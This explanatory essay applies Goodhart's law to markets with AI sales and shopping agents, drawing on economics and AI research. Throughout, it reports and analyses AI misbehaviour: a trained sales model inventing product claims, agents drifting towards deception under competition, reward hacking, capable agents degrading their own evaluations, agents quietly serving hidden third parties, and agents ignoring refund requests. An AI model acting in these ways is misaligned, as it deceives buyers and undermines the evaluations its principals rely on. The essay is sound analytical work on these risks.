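# Goodhart's law in markets with AI agents: how payments, attention and repeat use stop measuring value

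## What payments, attention and repeat use reveal about value

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for somebody by taking steps of its own, such as searching the web, writing to customers, haggling and sometimes paying. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, an overview of the economics of such agents, expect them to take over much of the searching, comparing and negotiating that people now do themselves or hire others to do. Whoever runs an agent can easily observe three signs of how well it is doing: whether people pay, whether they give it their attention, and whether they come back. All three give some information about whether the agent benefits anyone, but rewarding the agent for them tends to make them less informative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody makes it a target.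 How much there is to lose depends on how informative the measure was to begin with, which varies greatly with what people are buying.

### An agent that writes sales pitches

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built a small artificial market. They had two freely available language models, a Llama and a Qwen, each write pairs of sales pitches for electronics products from Amazon descriptions. Another language model played twenty customers, each with a different biography, who read each pair and chose a pitch. El and Zou used the pitch that most customers preferred as training data and discarded the other. After one pass through 1,024 products, they compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 products it had not seen. The trained Llama won about 56% of the choices, while Qwen hardly improved.

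A *signal* is something observable in a market that serves as evidence of value, here the customers' choice. *Value* is the benefit that a product or action brings to the people it affects, minus any harm, expense or inconvenience to them. Here it is mostly how well the product serves the customer who ordered it, minus the price and inconvenience. The *principal* is the person or firm the agent acts for, here the seller. The *counterparty* is the other side of the transaction, here the customer, who has her own interests and may be an AI. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, prompting or selection pushes the agent to raise the signal. El and Zou applied rather little, with two candidate pitches per product and a single round of training.

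Even so, some of the improvement was *gaming*, which means raising a signal without raising value in the way the signal suggests. For example, the model wrote about the same protective case for a Garmin watch before and after training. The untrained model did not mention what the case was made of. After training on the customers' choices, it mentioned "high-quality materials". After training on their written comments as well, it praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

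The amount of gaming was small. A checking model found misrepresentation in 2.28% of Llama's pitches before training and in 2.60% after the version of training with comments. El and Zou's abstract reports this as a 14% rise alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the plainer training method, under which misrepresentation reached only 2.41%. The checking model reviewed the pitches three times, and in two of those reviews it found the same rate before and after. The evidence for a rise looks stronger with a second audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and schooling. With that audience, misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every review.

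They then showed real people pairs of descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, so the pitches do appeal to humans. But nobody in the experiment, simulated or human, spent money on a product or received one, and much of what we learn about value from markets comes from people doing both.

### From choice to value

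Economists call the standard argument for inferring value from behaviour *revealed preference*. If a woman chooses one of two available things, she presumably prefers it to the other. If she pays $10 for it, she presumably expects it to be worth at least $10 to her. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to ask her what she values.

Let *v* be what the product is really worth to a buyer, *b* what she believes it is worth when she decides, and *p* the price. A purchase shows that *b* ≥ *p*. It indicates whether *v* ≥ *p* only if *b* is close to *v*, which is why the buyer must know what she is buying. A sales pitch can change *b* by informing her about *v*, or by mentioning details that have no bearing on *v*.

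The buyer must also be paying with her own money. An employee who books a hotel on the company card reveals something about his tastes but little about whether the room was worth the price to the company. An AI agent with a shopping budget also spends someone else's money every time it buys. According to Shahidi and colleagues, its choices can differ from what its principal wants because she cannot state her preferences in full or because the agent misreads the ones she did state. They add that people often have a poor grasp of their own preferences, which is a problem for revealed preference even without an agent.

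For payments to reveal value, the buyer must also be able to leave. If the only shop in town raises its prices and people keep buying, their purchases show only that they prefer the shop to going without. Shahidi and colleagues think platforms may come to require shoppers to use the platform's own agent. Sales through such an agent would be weak evidence that shoppers liked the agent.

The last condition is that the purchase harms nobody else, since the argument concerned only the person choosing. For example, an AI that writes a tailored cover letter in seconds is useful to each applicant, and applicants will pay for it. But employers then receive so many letters that they find it harder to pick out the right candidate. Revenue from the letter-writing tool would not reflect that harm.

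Payments, attention and repeat use fit this argument to different degrees. A payment shows willingness to give something up, and so sets a minimum on what the buyer expected. Someone who pays $10 may expect $11 worth of use or $200 worth. Attention is easier to give, so it shows less, only that something interested the person at that moment. But there is far more of it, and it covers things people look at and never buy. It also has to come from a person. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that counts of visits and clicks lose their worth as soon as bots produce them. Repeat use shows a choice made after experience. By the second purchase *b* has had a chance to move towards *v*, so a returning customer is usually better evidence than a new one.

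### What the buyer can find out, and when

How far *b* moves depends on the product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search qualities*, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a good before purchase, from *experience qualities*, which she cannot. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson 1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality.

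Payment is good evidence of search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay. A seller who exaggerates how a dress looks gains little, because the buyer sees it first. Nelson allowed for some cheating, since a buyer who has travelled to the shop may accept a disappointing dress if making another trip would be worse. Online, buyers can no longer check some of these qualities before paying. A buyer can feel the material of a watch case in a shop, but on a web page she has only the seller's claims until the parcel arrives.

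For experience qualities, the first payment mostly reflects what the buyer expected. According to Nelson, the buyer's main power is deciding whether to buy again, and he worked out when that power is enough to keep advertising honest. A claim is believable if believing it does not add to the seller's profit on first sales, or if the seller can make it true at no cost. "A remedy for upset stomachs" is generally believable because people with athlete's foot won't buy it, and a firm whose customers all have stomach trouble may as well make a stomach remedy. "Most soothing" is not, because the maker of the least soothing remedy has just as much reason to print it. The silicone claim isn't believable either, because it attracts first-time buyers and changing the material costs money. Buyers also have little power to punish a false claim by not buying again, since few people buy a second case for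 the same watch.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot properly judge even after buying them. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still have this worry after they have paid the bill. Even repeat purchases are weak evidence of the quality of such goods. A patient who returns to the same doctor for years shows that she trusts him, but her trust may rest on his manner.

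Much of what AI agents offer has credence qualities, which users cannot judge even after use. A shopper who asks an assistant for the best vacuum cleaner can judge the vacuum cleaner after a month, but she will probably never learn whether a better one was on sale, or whether the assistant passed over it for somebody else's benefit. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for parties, such as advertisers or the company that supplies the model, whose interests an agent may serve while appearing to work only for its user. If the user cannot detect this, the agent's loyalty is also a credence quality, and her continued use of the agent is weak evidence of it.

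### Price, profit and surplus

Suppose the watch case costs $6 to make (*c*) and sells for $10 (*p*), and a buyer gets $15 worth of use from it (*v*). The buyer's gain, which economists call *consumer surplus*, is *v* − *p*, or $5. The seller's *profit* is *p* − *c*, or $4. Their combined gain, the *total surplus*, is *v* − *c*, or $9. It doesn't depend on the price, which only determines how the buyer and seller divide the gain.

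The pitch about silicone then brings in a second buyer, who has no use for a case of any other material and gets $4 of value from this one. The seller again charges $10 and makes $4, so the two transactions look identical in the sales figures. But this buyer is $6 worse off, and total surplus is minus $2.

Total surplus, less any harm to outsiders, is the closest monetary measure of value as defined above, though it counts a dollar the same whoever gets it. Profit can rise without any change in total surplus. A seller who learns exactly how much each customer would pay can charge the first buyer $14.50 for the same case, and profit more than doubles while total surplus stays at $9. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such personalised pricing easier. It may allow some sales that a single price would have prevented, but that does not determine who gets the gain.

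Good information does not guarantee that customers benefit, either. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models an expert who sets prices and recommends a treatment, and a customer who can pay to check the recommendation. The customer ends up with a surplus only when the cost of checking is between two extremes. If checking is free, the expert's prices take the whole gain. If it costs too much ever to be worthwhile, she loses the surplus by wastefully rejecting recommendations.

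### How an agent comes to follow a signal

El and Zou used *fine-tuning on feedback*, which adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the winning pitches more probable. Training lowers −log π(*m* | *a*), where π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes the winning pitch *m* when given product *a*. Any trait the winning pitches share also becomes more probable, whether it is clear prose or an invented claim about silicone. The version with comments also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of the two pitches. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) reports strategic deception in a simulated bargaining experiment that evaluated and fine-tuned agents.

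*Search over prompts* changes an agent's instructions without changing the model's weights. For example, a shop might write fifty versions of the instructions, or have another program write them, then try each on a share of its visitors and keep the one that sells most. This suits the many firms and individuals who rent a model and cannot retrain it. Stocker and Lehr name prompting as one of the few adjustments open to an ordinary user.

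An agent can also *adapt within a conversation*. It might mention a discount after the customer objects to the price, or say more about the warranty after the customer responds well to a remark about it. The model's weights don't change, and the adjustment ends with the conversation unless the agent keeps notes.

*Market selection*, the survival and copying of agents that earn more, can happen without anyone training them. If a hundred shops install differently worded sales agents and never edit them, some shops will do better and others will copy their agents, until the agents still in use look much as if somebody had trained them on sales. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so this could happen much faster than it does among human salespeople. It is also harder to trace, because there is no reward to look up, as there is when a firm fine-tunes an agent on sales.

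*Evolving Deception* (2026) gives some idea of what competition can favour, although its agents revise themselves rather than being replaced by a market. In a simulated bidding arena, they drifted towards deception without being prompted to, and honest strategies lost out. The arena may not fully capture long-run reputation, which Nelson relied on to keep sellers honest.

### Where agents buy and sell now

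At the end of 2026, AI agents advise and sell far more often than they buy. Salesforce, which supplies shopping agents to retailers, surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in four English-speaking countries. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026), a Greek press report on the survey, 39% had used a brand's own shopping agent and 31% had tried a personal one, mainly to compare prices, features and reviews or to find gift ideas. Only 19% of those with a personal agent had used it at the payment stage, and 73% of consumers were not ready to trust one with their card details. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, a Salesforce manager says about 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy for them.

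Salesforce also forecast that AI would "influence" $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week of Black Friday, 21% of the total, and that a third of retailers would have a shopping agent on their sites. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) notes that such estimates rest partly on assumptions used to extrapolate to the whole industry. A year earlier, TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside data to support similar claims by Salesforce.

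Figures conflict on whether AI brings in better customers. Adobe found that on Cyber Monday visitors who reached American shops from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. The analytics firm Quantum Metric, looking at the five days before, found that 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, against 3.82% of all retail visits. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) compares the two. Adobe counts clicks on links. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that Adobe does not give the share of visits or revenue that comes from AI. Even if Adobe is right, the higher rate may reflect who clicks rather than the advice, because people who have already asked a chatbot which headphones to get may be closer to buying.

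Software also pays software, usually for data or computing time. In research it commissioned with the data firm Artemis, Visa counted 109.6 million payments, worth about $15.0 million in total, over x402 between May 2025 and 21 April 2026. x402 was the larger of the two payment systems studied, and the count excludes wash trades and tests that Artemis could identify. The average payment was about 14 cents by these figures, although Visa's own summary puts it at a fraction of a cent. American shoppers spent roughly a thousand times the x402 total, $15.6 billion, online on Cyber Monday alone.

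## Why rewarding a signal can make it less informative

A shop with an AI sales agent sees its takings every day and will naturally use them to decide which version of the agent to keep. In the 1970s, economists and social scientists described how a figure tends to become less informative when people use it this way. Their cases came from central banking, policing and schools, but most of the reasoning also applies to sales.

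### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Each set targets for a measure of the money in circulation that had kept a stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In his own account, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a relationship can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were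 collected.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will damage the activity it was supposed to track. A reprint, Campbell (2011), gives the example of police forces that had to report what share of crimes they solved. Some officers put off recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the figure misleading. Burglars could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, many of which they had probably not committed, and this distorted criminal justice as well as the figure.

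The economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. According to the *Lucas critique*, people's behaviour depends on the rules they face, so a relationship measured under old rules may not hold under new ones. For example, a shop might notice that customers who abandon a full basket usually come back and buy if it emails them a discount. If its agent then sends the discount every time, regular customers will learn to abandon their baskets. Goodhart thinks his law is slightly more general, because the people who set a target also like to show that they have met it and may overlook manipulation. A manager who chose a sales agent has the same reason not to examine closely how it sells.

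### Four ways a signal can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under the name. They call the simplest *regressional*. Suppose a shop tries out many sales pitches for a week each. A pitch's sales depend partly on how well it matches customers with things they want, and partly on luck. Let the signal be *S* = *V* + *N*, where *V* is value and *N* is noise, and let both be independent standard normal variables, which means bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1. The best pitch has a reading of 4. Since *V* and *N* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, we should expect each to have contributed equally, so the expected value is 2. In general,

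E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*N*)).

Nobody has cheated, and the shop was right to pick this pitch, because a higher reading still goes with higher expected value. But the shop should expect a reading of about 2 next week. Part of the breakdown Goodhart noticed may have happened this way, since the measure with the steadiest record was probably steady partly by luck.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, because you can use the formula above to calculate how much to discount a reading. The discount matters most when some readings are noisier than others. A new seller with a rating of 4 and a noise variance of 3 has an expected value of 1. An established seller with a rating of 3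 and a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 2, so the buyer should prefer the established seller despite the lower rating.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the signal into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Human sellers who answer questions within an hour probably run their shops more carefully than those who take a day. An AI agent answers in two seconds. Buyers had no data on sellers that fast when they learned to trust quick replies, and a two-second reply shows only that the seller has installed an agent. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply.

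In *causal* Goodhart, somebody changes the signal without changing whatever linked it to value. Customers who talk to a sales assistant for a long time may buy more because they were seriously interested to begin with. If the shop tells its agent to prolong every conversation, the conversations get longer but the customers are no more interested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an imperfect score, gives a similar example. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model trained to write longer answers can do so without adding information.

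*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. In Campbell's example from Texarkana, contractors teaching disadvantaged children would earn money for each pupil's improvement on a test, so they taught the answers to questions on it. They argued that the agreed goal was a better score. An online marketplace that ranks sellers by how few goods customers return has the same problem, since a seller can improve its ranking by making returns harder. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the other party already had a conflicting goal from "cobra effects", where the reward creates the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

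The mechanisms often occur together. If a firm keeps whichever sales agent earns the most, it selects for luck and for whatever tricks the agents have found, and it may push agents towards behaviour that nobody has tried before.

### When display is cheaper than quality

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) summarises two classic economic results about pay that depends on only part of what people do. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Baker showed in 1992 that pay based on an imperfect measure systematically distorts behaviour. A small model based on similar ideas shows how sales could rise while customers end up worse off.

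Let an agent choose how much quality *q* to provide and how much display *m*. Display is anything that raises the signal without improving what the customer gets, such as flattering adjectives. A unit of quality adds 1 to the signal, while a unit of display adds *b*. The agent earns *w* for each unit of signal, so *w* measures the optimisation pressure. Its costs are *q*²/2 and *m*²/2, which means that each further unit is more expensive than the last. The agent then maximises

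*w*(*q* + *bm*) − (*q*² + *m*²)/2.

It adds quality until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at *q* = *w*. It adds display until *m* = *bw*. The signal is therefore *q* + *bm* = *w*(1 + *b*²). If each unit of display does the customer harm *h*, for instance by leading her to buy something unsuitable, then value is *q* − *hm* = *w*(1 − *hb*). With *h* = 0.3:

| Effect of display on the signal (*b*) | Quality | Display | Signal | Value |
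|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | *w* | 0.2*w* | 1.04*w* | 0.94*w* |
| 2 | *w* | 2*w* | 5*w* | 0.4*w* |
| 4 | *w* | 4*w* | 17*w* | −0.2*w* |

When *b* goes from 2 to 4, the signal more than triples while value turns negative. A manager who looked only at sales would think this agent was the best so far. Value reaches zero at *b* = 1/*h*, or about 3.3. Because value is proportional to *w*, stronger optimisation pressure benefits customers below that point and harms them above it.

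Quality never falls in this model because display doesn't take time away from it. If the two competed for the same hours, customers would probably get lower quality too. Researchers who study strategic classification, where people change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm, make much the same distinction between gaming and real improvement.

AI agents make display cheap. A language model can write a thousand versions of a pitch for very little money, while a better watch case costs as much to make as before. Suppose *b* stays at 2, so customers are no easier to impress, but display costs half as much, *m*²/4 instead of *m*²/2. The agent then chooses *m* = 4*w*, the signal rises from 5*w* to 9*w*, and value falls from 0.4*w* to −0.2*w*. The loss comes entirely from the lower cost of display. The sales agent in El and Zou's experiment couldn't change the products, so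 it could respond to the reward only by changing what it wrote.

Some of what it wrote may have helped customers. If a pitch tells the customer which watches the case fits, she is more likely to buy the right case, and *h* is negative. AI may also make quality cheaper, particularly where the product is text or software. If quality and display both cost half as much in the example, value doubles to 0.8*w*. The outcome depends on which cost falls faster, which is likely to be the cost of display for an agent that only sells other people's goods.

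### When some sellers game better than others

Buyers often use a signal only to rank sellers, and the ranking can stay correct despite a lot of gaming if all sellers game the signal equally. Suppose two sellers have qualities of 3 and 2. If each inflates its signal by 2, the signals are 5 and 4, and the better seller still ranks first. If the better seller inflates its signal by 1 and the worse one by 3, the signals are 4 and 5, and the buyer picks the worse seller.

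In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the signal. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their ability to game and less about how they would naturally act. This resembles regressional Goodhart with noise that grows with the reward. In a simplified version, the signal is *S* = *V* + *tG*, where *V* is a seller's quality, *G* is the seller's gaming ability and *t* is how much is at stake. *V* and *G* are independent standard normal variables. When *t* = 1, a reading of 4 implies an expected quality of 2, as it did for the sales pitches. When *t* = 3, the same reading implies an expected quality of only 0.4, and gaming accounts for the other 3.6.

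Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a signal to more people can make it less informative for those already using it. For example, if shopping agents across the web start consulting a marketplace's seller ratings, good ratings become more valuable, sellers put more effort into gaming them, and the marketplace's own customers get worse information.

AI could conceivably improve the ranking if every seller rents the same language model, because their ability to write good copy would become more equal. But a large seller can fine-tune its agent on millions of its own sales, which gives it an advantage that may have little to do with its products. Even if all sellers game the ranking equally, a customer who correctly identifies the better seller can still believe an exaggerated claim and pay too much.

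### Gaming as the result of limited evaluation

AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where an agent scores well on its evaluation without doing what its principal wanted. Developers usually treat each case as a bug to fix, but Wang and Huang argue that there will always be more cases, because any evaluation covers only some of what matters.

In this model, the quality of an agent's work has *N* dimensions, and the evaluation covers *K* of them. The principal gives dimension *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ. The agent has a fixed budget of effort and gives each unmeasured dimension a weight of (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour in place of the principal's goals. It gives each measured dimension a weight of (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ + λ*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the reward for that dimension. Because of the extra λ*r*ᵢ, the agent always puts less effort into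 the unmeasured dimensions than the principal would like, except where the ideal effort was zero.

Suppose a shopping assistant divides its computing time between searching for the right product, which nobody checks, and writing a clear answer, which users rate. Users care equally about both. Let λ be a half, let the *w*s and the reward be 1, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The search then has a weight of 0.5 and the answer a weight of 1, so the assistant spends 20% of its time on the search and 80% on the answer, when the ideal split is half and half. But the user loses only about 5% of the value the ideal split would give, and 11% more computing time would make up for the loss.

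The size of the loss matters because Wang and Huang's theorem compares the agent only with an ideal one that has the same budget. The theorem shows that there is some loss, but not that value falls as the signal rises or that anyone would be better off without the agent. It also requires λ to be above zero, meaning that the agent cares to some degree about its score for its own sake. That seems a fair assumption about current systems. Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one dimension does not improve another, although they accept that the distortion is smaller when, say, careful reasoning improves both accuracy and clarity.

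Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents with many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that could go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 33 dimensions of quality and 100 tools give 2,575. Evaluators who cover two dimensions per tool would cover about 60% of the dimensions with 10 tools and about 8% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools.

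This doesn't follow from Wang and Huang's model, because their proof relies on lower coverage always meaning more distortion, and in the model it doesn't. With no evaluation, every dimension has a weight of (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ, which is proportional to what the principal wants, so the agent divides its effort perfectly. The number of uncovered dimensions is also a poor guide to the damage, since many interactions between tools may hardly matter to anyone. More tools may still give an agent more room for gaming, and Wang and Huang sensibly suggest testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring how well it does on things that the evaluation leaves out.

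They also claim that an evaluation which produces a single score covers only one dimension. But a single number, such as a payment, can reflect many qualities if the person who sets it weighs them correctly. A buyer who can see everything about a product and pays what it is worth to her gives the agent the right incentive. The incentive can go wrong when she cannot see some of the product's qualities, or when the number leaves out something that matters. Campbell describes Soviet nail factories whose targets did not depend on which nails anyone needed. The factories made the largest nails when the target was weight and the smallest when it was the number of items.

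### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

So far, the agent's actions have not changed the evaluation itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded deliberate manipulation of the score, on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak for it, and warned that the results might not hold for stronger models. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents start to degrade their own evaluation above some threshold of capability. They call behaviour below this threshold the Goodhart regime and behaviour above it the Campbell regime.

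A sales agent in the Goodhart regime might improve the features that comparison sites list and neglect the rest. In the Campbell regime, it might write terms too complicated for the sites to compare. The argument that agents move from the first regime to the second above some threshold of capability rests on diminishing returns. A weak agent gains a lot from extra effort on its work, so it has no reason to spend effort on anything else. As an agent gets stronger, it gains less from further work and more from making the evaluation miss things, until weakening the evaluation is the better use of its effort. Wang and Huang add that just above the threshold, a more capable agent might leave its principal worse off.

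They acknowledge that they have proved neither claim. The argument requires the net benefit of manipulation to grow steadily with capability, which they have not shown in general. It also assumes that evaluation never covers more as agents become more capable. They defend this by saying that capable agents produce more complex work, which is harder to judge. But buyers can have capable agents too. A shopper's agent can read forty pages of terms in seconds, which she would never have done herself. If evaluators improve as fast as the agents they evaluate, there may be no threshold. The conjecture is most plausible where only the seller has a capable agent.

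### Selection for usefulness and deception together

Agents don't have to plan any of this. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide what share of computing power each system gets. That share is the system's *fitness*, because it determines how many descendants it has. The same arithmetic roughly applies to market selection, with revenue in place of computing power.

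Harris first shows that fitness need not rise, because a good system can design bad successors. He then adds two conditions to rule this out. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest level any reachable design can achieve. The locking condition is fairly easy to imagine in a market, where a shop can keep running the old version of its agent.

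He then defines fitness as the sum of a contribution from usefulness and one from deceiving the people who judge the systems. Suppose usefulness can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. A system can reach the maximum of 13 only by being as useful and as deceptive as possible. Each generation multiplies a lineage by its fitness, so the size of a lineage at 13 relative to an honest one at 10 grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation. If they start out equal, the deceptive lineage is 190 times as large after 20 generations. It is no less useful than the honest one, so customers might even end up better off than at the start, depending on how much the deception hurts them.

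The assumptions nearly guarantee this result. Harris assumes that any level of usefulness can go with any level of deception, that their contributions to fitness add up, and that deceptive systems are as likely as honest ones to design useful successors. If deception always raises fitness, a process that finds the fittest design will find a deceptive one. But if each unit of deception gains 1 unit of fitness from new customers and loses 2 units from old customers who don't return, the fittest design is honest. This could happen with experience qualities, which customers discover through use. It is less likely with credence qualities, because a customer who never discovers the deception has no reason to leave.

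Harris also leaves out how humans and the systems respond to each other's behavior. If buyers learned to ignore a certain kind of claim, the contribution from deception would fall. His result concerns the very long run and doesn't show how soon deception would spread.

One proposal is to use objective, automated tests to decide which systems reproduce. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, although it wouldn't prevent other kinds of reward hacking. The proposal is hard to apply in a market, because success in most markets means persuading somebody to buy.

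### When a rewarded signal stays informative

In all of these models, a signal can remain useful after somebody starts rewarding it. It works best when improving quality is the easiest way to raise the signal. In the model of quality and display, quality accounts for 1/(1 + *b*²) of the signal, which is 96% when *b* = 0.2 and about 6% when *b* = 4. Suppose an agent sells weather forecasts to an electricity trader, who compares each forecast with the next day's weather before renewing. Flattering language will do little for sales, so the agent has to forecast well, and stronger incentives are likely to produce better forecasts. Where display is more effective, a principal can give the signal less weight, but this also weakens the incentive for quality.

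Some signals also stay informative because little depends on them. Campbell observed that people in his part of the United States trusted the census more than the vote count, and he thought they were right to. Votes had always decided who got jobs and money, whereas politicians had made little use of the census until recently. A shop may learn more from an unrewarded figure, such as how often customers ask for help with a product, than from its sales. The figure will probably become less informative if the shop starts rewarding agents for keeping it low.

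Even under strong selection, the result depends on how large the gap between signal and value can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the form that applies depends on the *tail* of the gap, meaning how often the gap takes extreme values.

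Normally distributed variables have thin tails, and they produce what *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the benign outcome. In the sales pitch example, the correlation between signal and value is 0.71 across all pitches but only about 0.27 among those with readings above 4, so the signal is a poor way to choose among the highest-scoring pitches. Yet those pitches have an average value of about 2.2, compared with 0 for all pitches, and that average keeps rising as the shop becomes more selective.

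If a few pitches sell enormously well for reasons unrelated to value, such as a false promise to cure baldness, extremely high sales are more likely to come from one of those pitches than from a superb product. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case of this kind in which the largest gaps between the signal and value also tend to occur where value is lowest. The expected value of products whose signal exceeds a threshold then falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In one version, doubling an already high threshold cuts expected value to about a quarter. The case is plausible, since bad products may well have the most to gain from exaggeration, but Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed it mathematically and did not estimate it from sales. They leave measuring the distribution of such extreme gaps in real applications to future work.

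## How payments can rise without more value

Nobody seems to have measured how far sales differ from value across a whole market, but some causes of the gap are easy to observe. A seller's revenue can rise because the seller paid itself, because customers believed something false, or because part of the cost came later or fell on someone outside the sale. Payment records look much the same in all these cases.

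### Two bags for sale

Suppose a seller's agent persuades a buyer that a travel bag is worth $50 to her, and she pays $35. The bag costs $10 to make and turns out to be worth only $20 to her. The seller makes a profit of $25, the buyer is $15 worse off, and total surplus is $10. An honest rival sells a better bag for $25. This bag also costs $10 to make and is worth $30 to the buyer, as she expects. The rival makes a profit of $15, the buyer gains $5, and total surplus is $20.

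Anyone who keeps the more profitable agent will keep the dishonest one, although it creates half as much value. The buyer's choice won't correct this, because if she believes both sellers, she expects to gain $15 from the first bag and only $5 from the second.

Repeat purchases could make the honest seller more profitable, since two honest sales earn $30 and the dishonest seller may make only one sale, for $25. Refunds could have the same effect. If a share *r* of the disappointed buyers get their $35 back and the returned bags are worthless, the dishonest seller's average profit per sale is 25 − 35*r*. This falls below the honest seller's $15 when *r* exceeds about 29%. An agent can keep *r* near zero by ignoring refund requests.

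The table adds two sellers. One buys its own bag and never ships it. The other sells the same bag as the honest seller but cuts its production cost to $4 by dumping waste, which the town then pays $12 to clean up.

| Sale | Payment | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Effect on others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $25 | $15 | $5 | 0 | $20 |
| Buyer misled | $35 | $25 | −$15 | 0 | $10 |
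| Seller pays itself | $35 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Cost passed to the town | $25 | $21 | $5 | −$12 | $14 |

An agent rewarded for revenue can do as well by buying its own product as by deceiving a customer. An agent rewarded for profit gains nothing from buying its own product, unless the apparent sales attract real customers or investors. Rewarding profit therefore discourages fabricated sales better than rewarding revenue does, but it still favours misleading buyers and dumping waste over selling honestly.

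### Sellers that pay themselves

*Wash trading* means trading with yourself to make a market look busier than it is. George Mason University's *Self-dealing has a long history on crypto exchanges* (2024) describes research that traces the practice back to bitcoin's beginnings. Wash trading is cheap when the money comes straight back and fees are low, as is the case with x402, a system that programs use to pay each other and that Visa studied with the data firm Artemis.

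x402 builds payment into an ordinary web request. A program asks a server for something, such as a page of data, and the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed permission to take the money. A company called a facilitator then checks the permission, records the payment on a public blockchain and pays the network's fee. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, notes that nothing in this process requires an AI agent, and that an ordinary script leaves an identical record.

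x402 itself takes no cut, so someone who controls both wallets gets the whole payment back and can send it again. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that on Base, one of the main blockchains involved, the network fee is about a fifth of a typical small payment, and the facilitator bears it. Ten dollars sent round 100,000 times would look like $1 million of sales. This is display in the sense of the earlier model, at almost no cost to the seller.

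Artemis built a filter to remove such payments. Levine writes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that it flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money round in a circle. The crypto news site CryptoRank reports that as of December 2025 Artemis linked about 48% of transactions and 81% of their value to artificial activity. If both figures cover the same payments, the flagged ones were on average four to five times as large as the rest. The share of transactions flagged also varies a lot over time. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, found that between early November 2025 and early February 2026 the filter flagged 64% of transactions on average, and 90% on the worst day.

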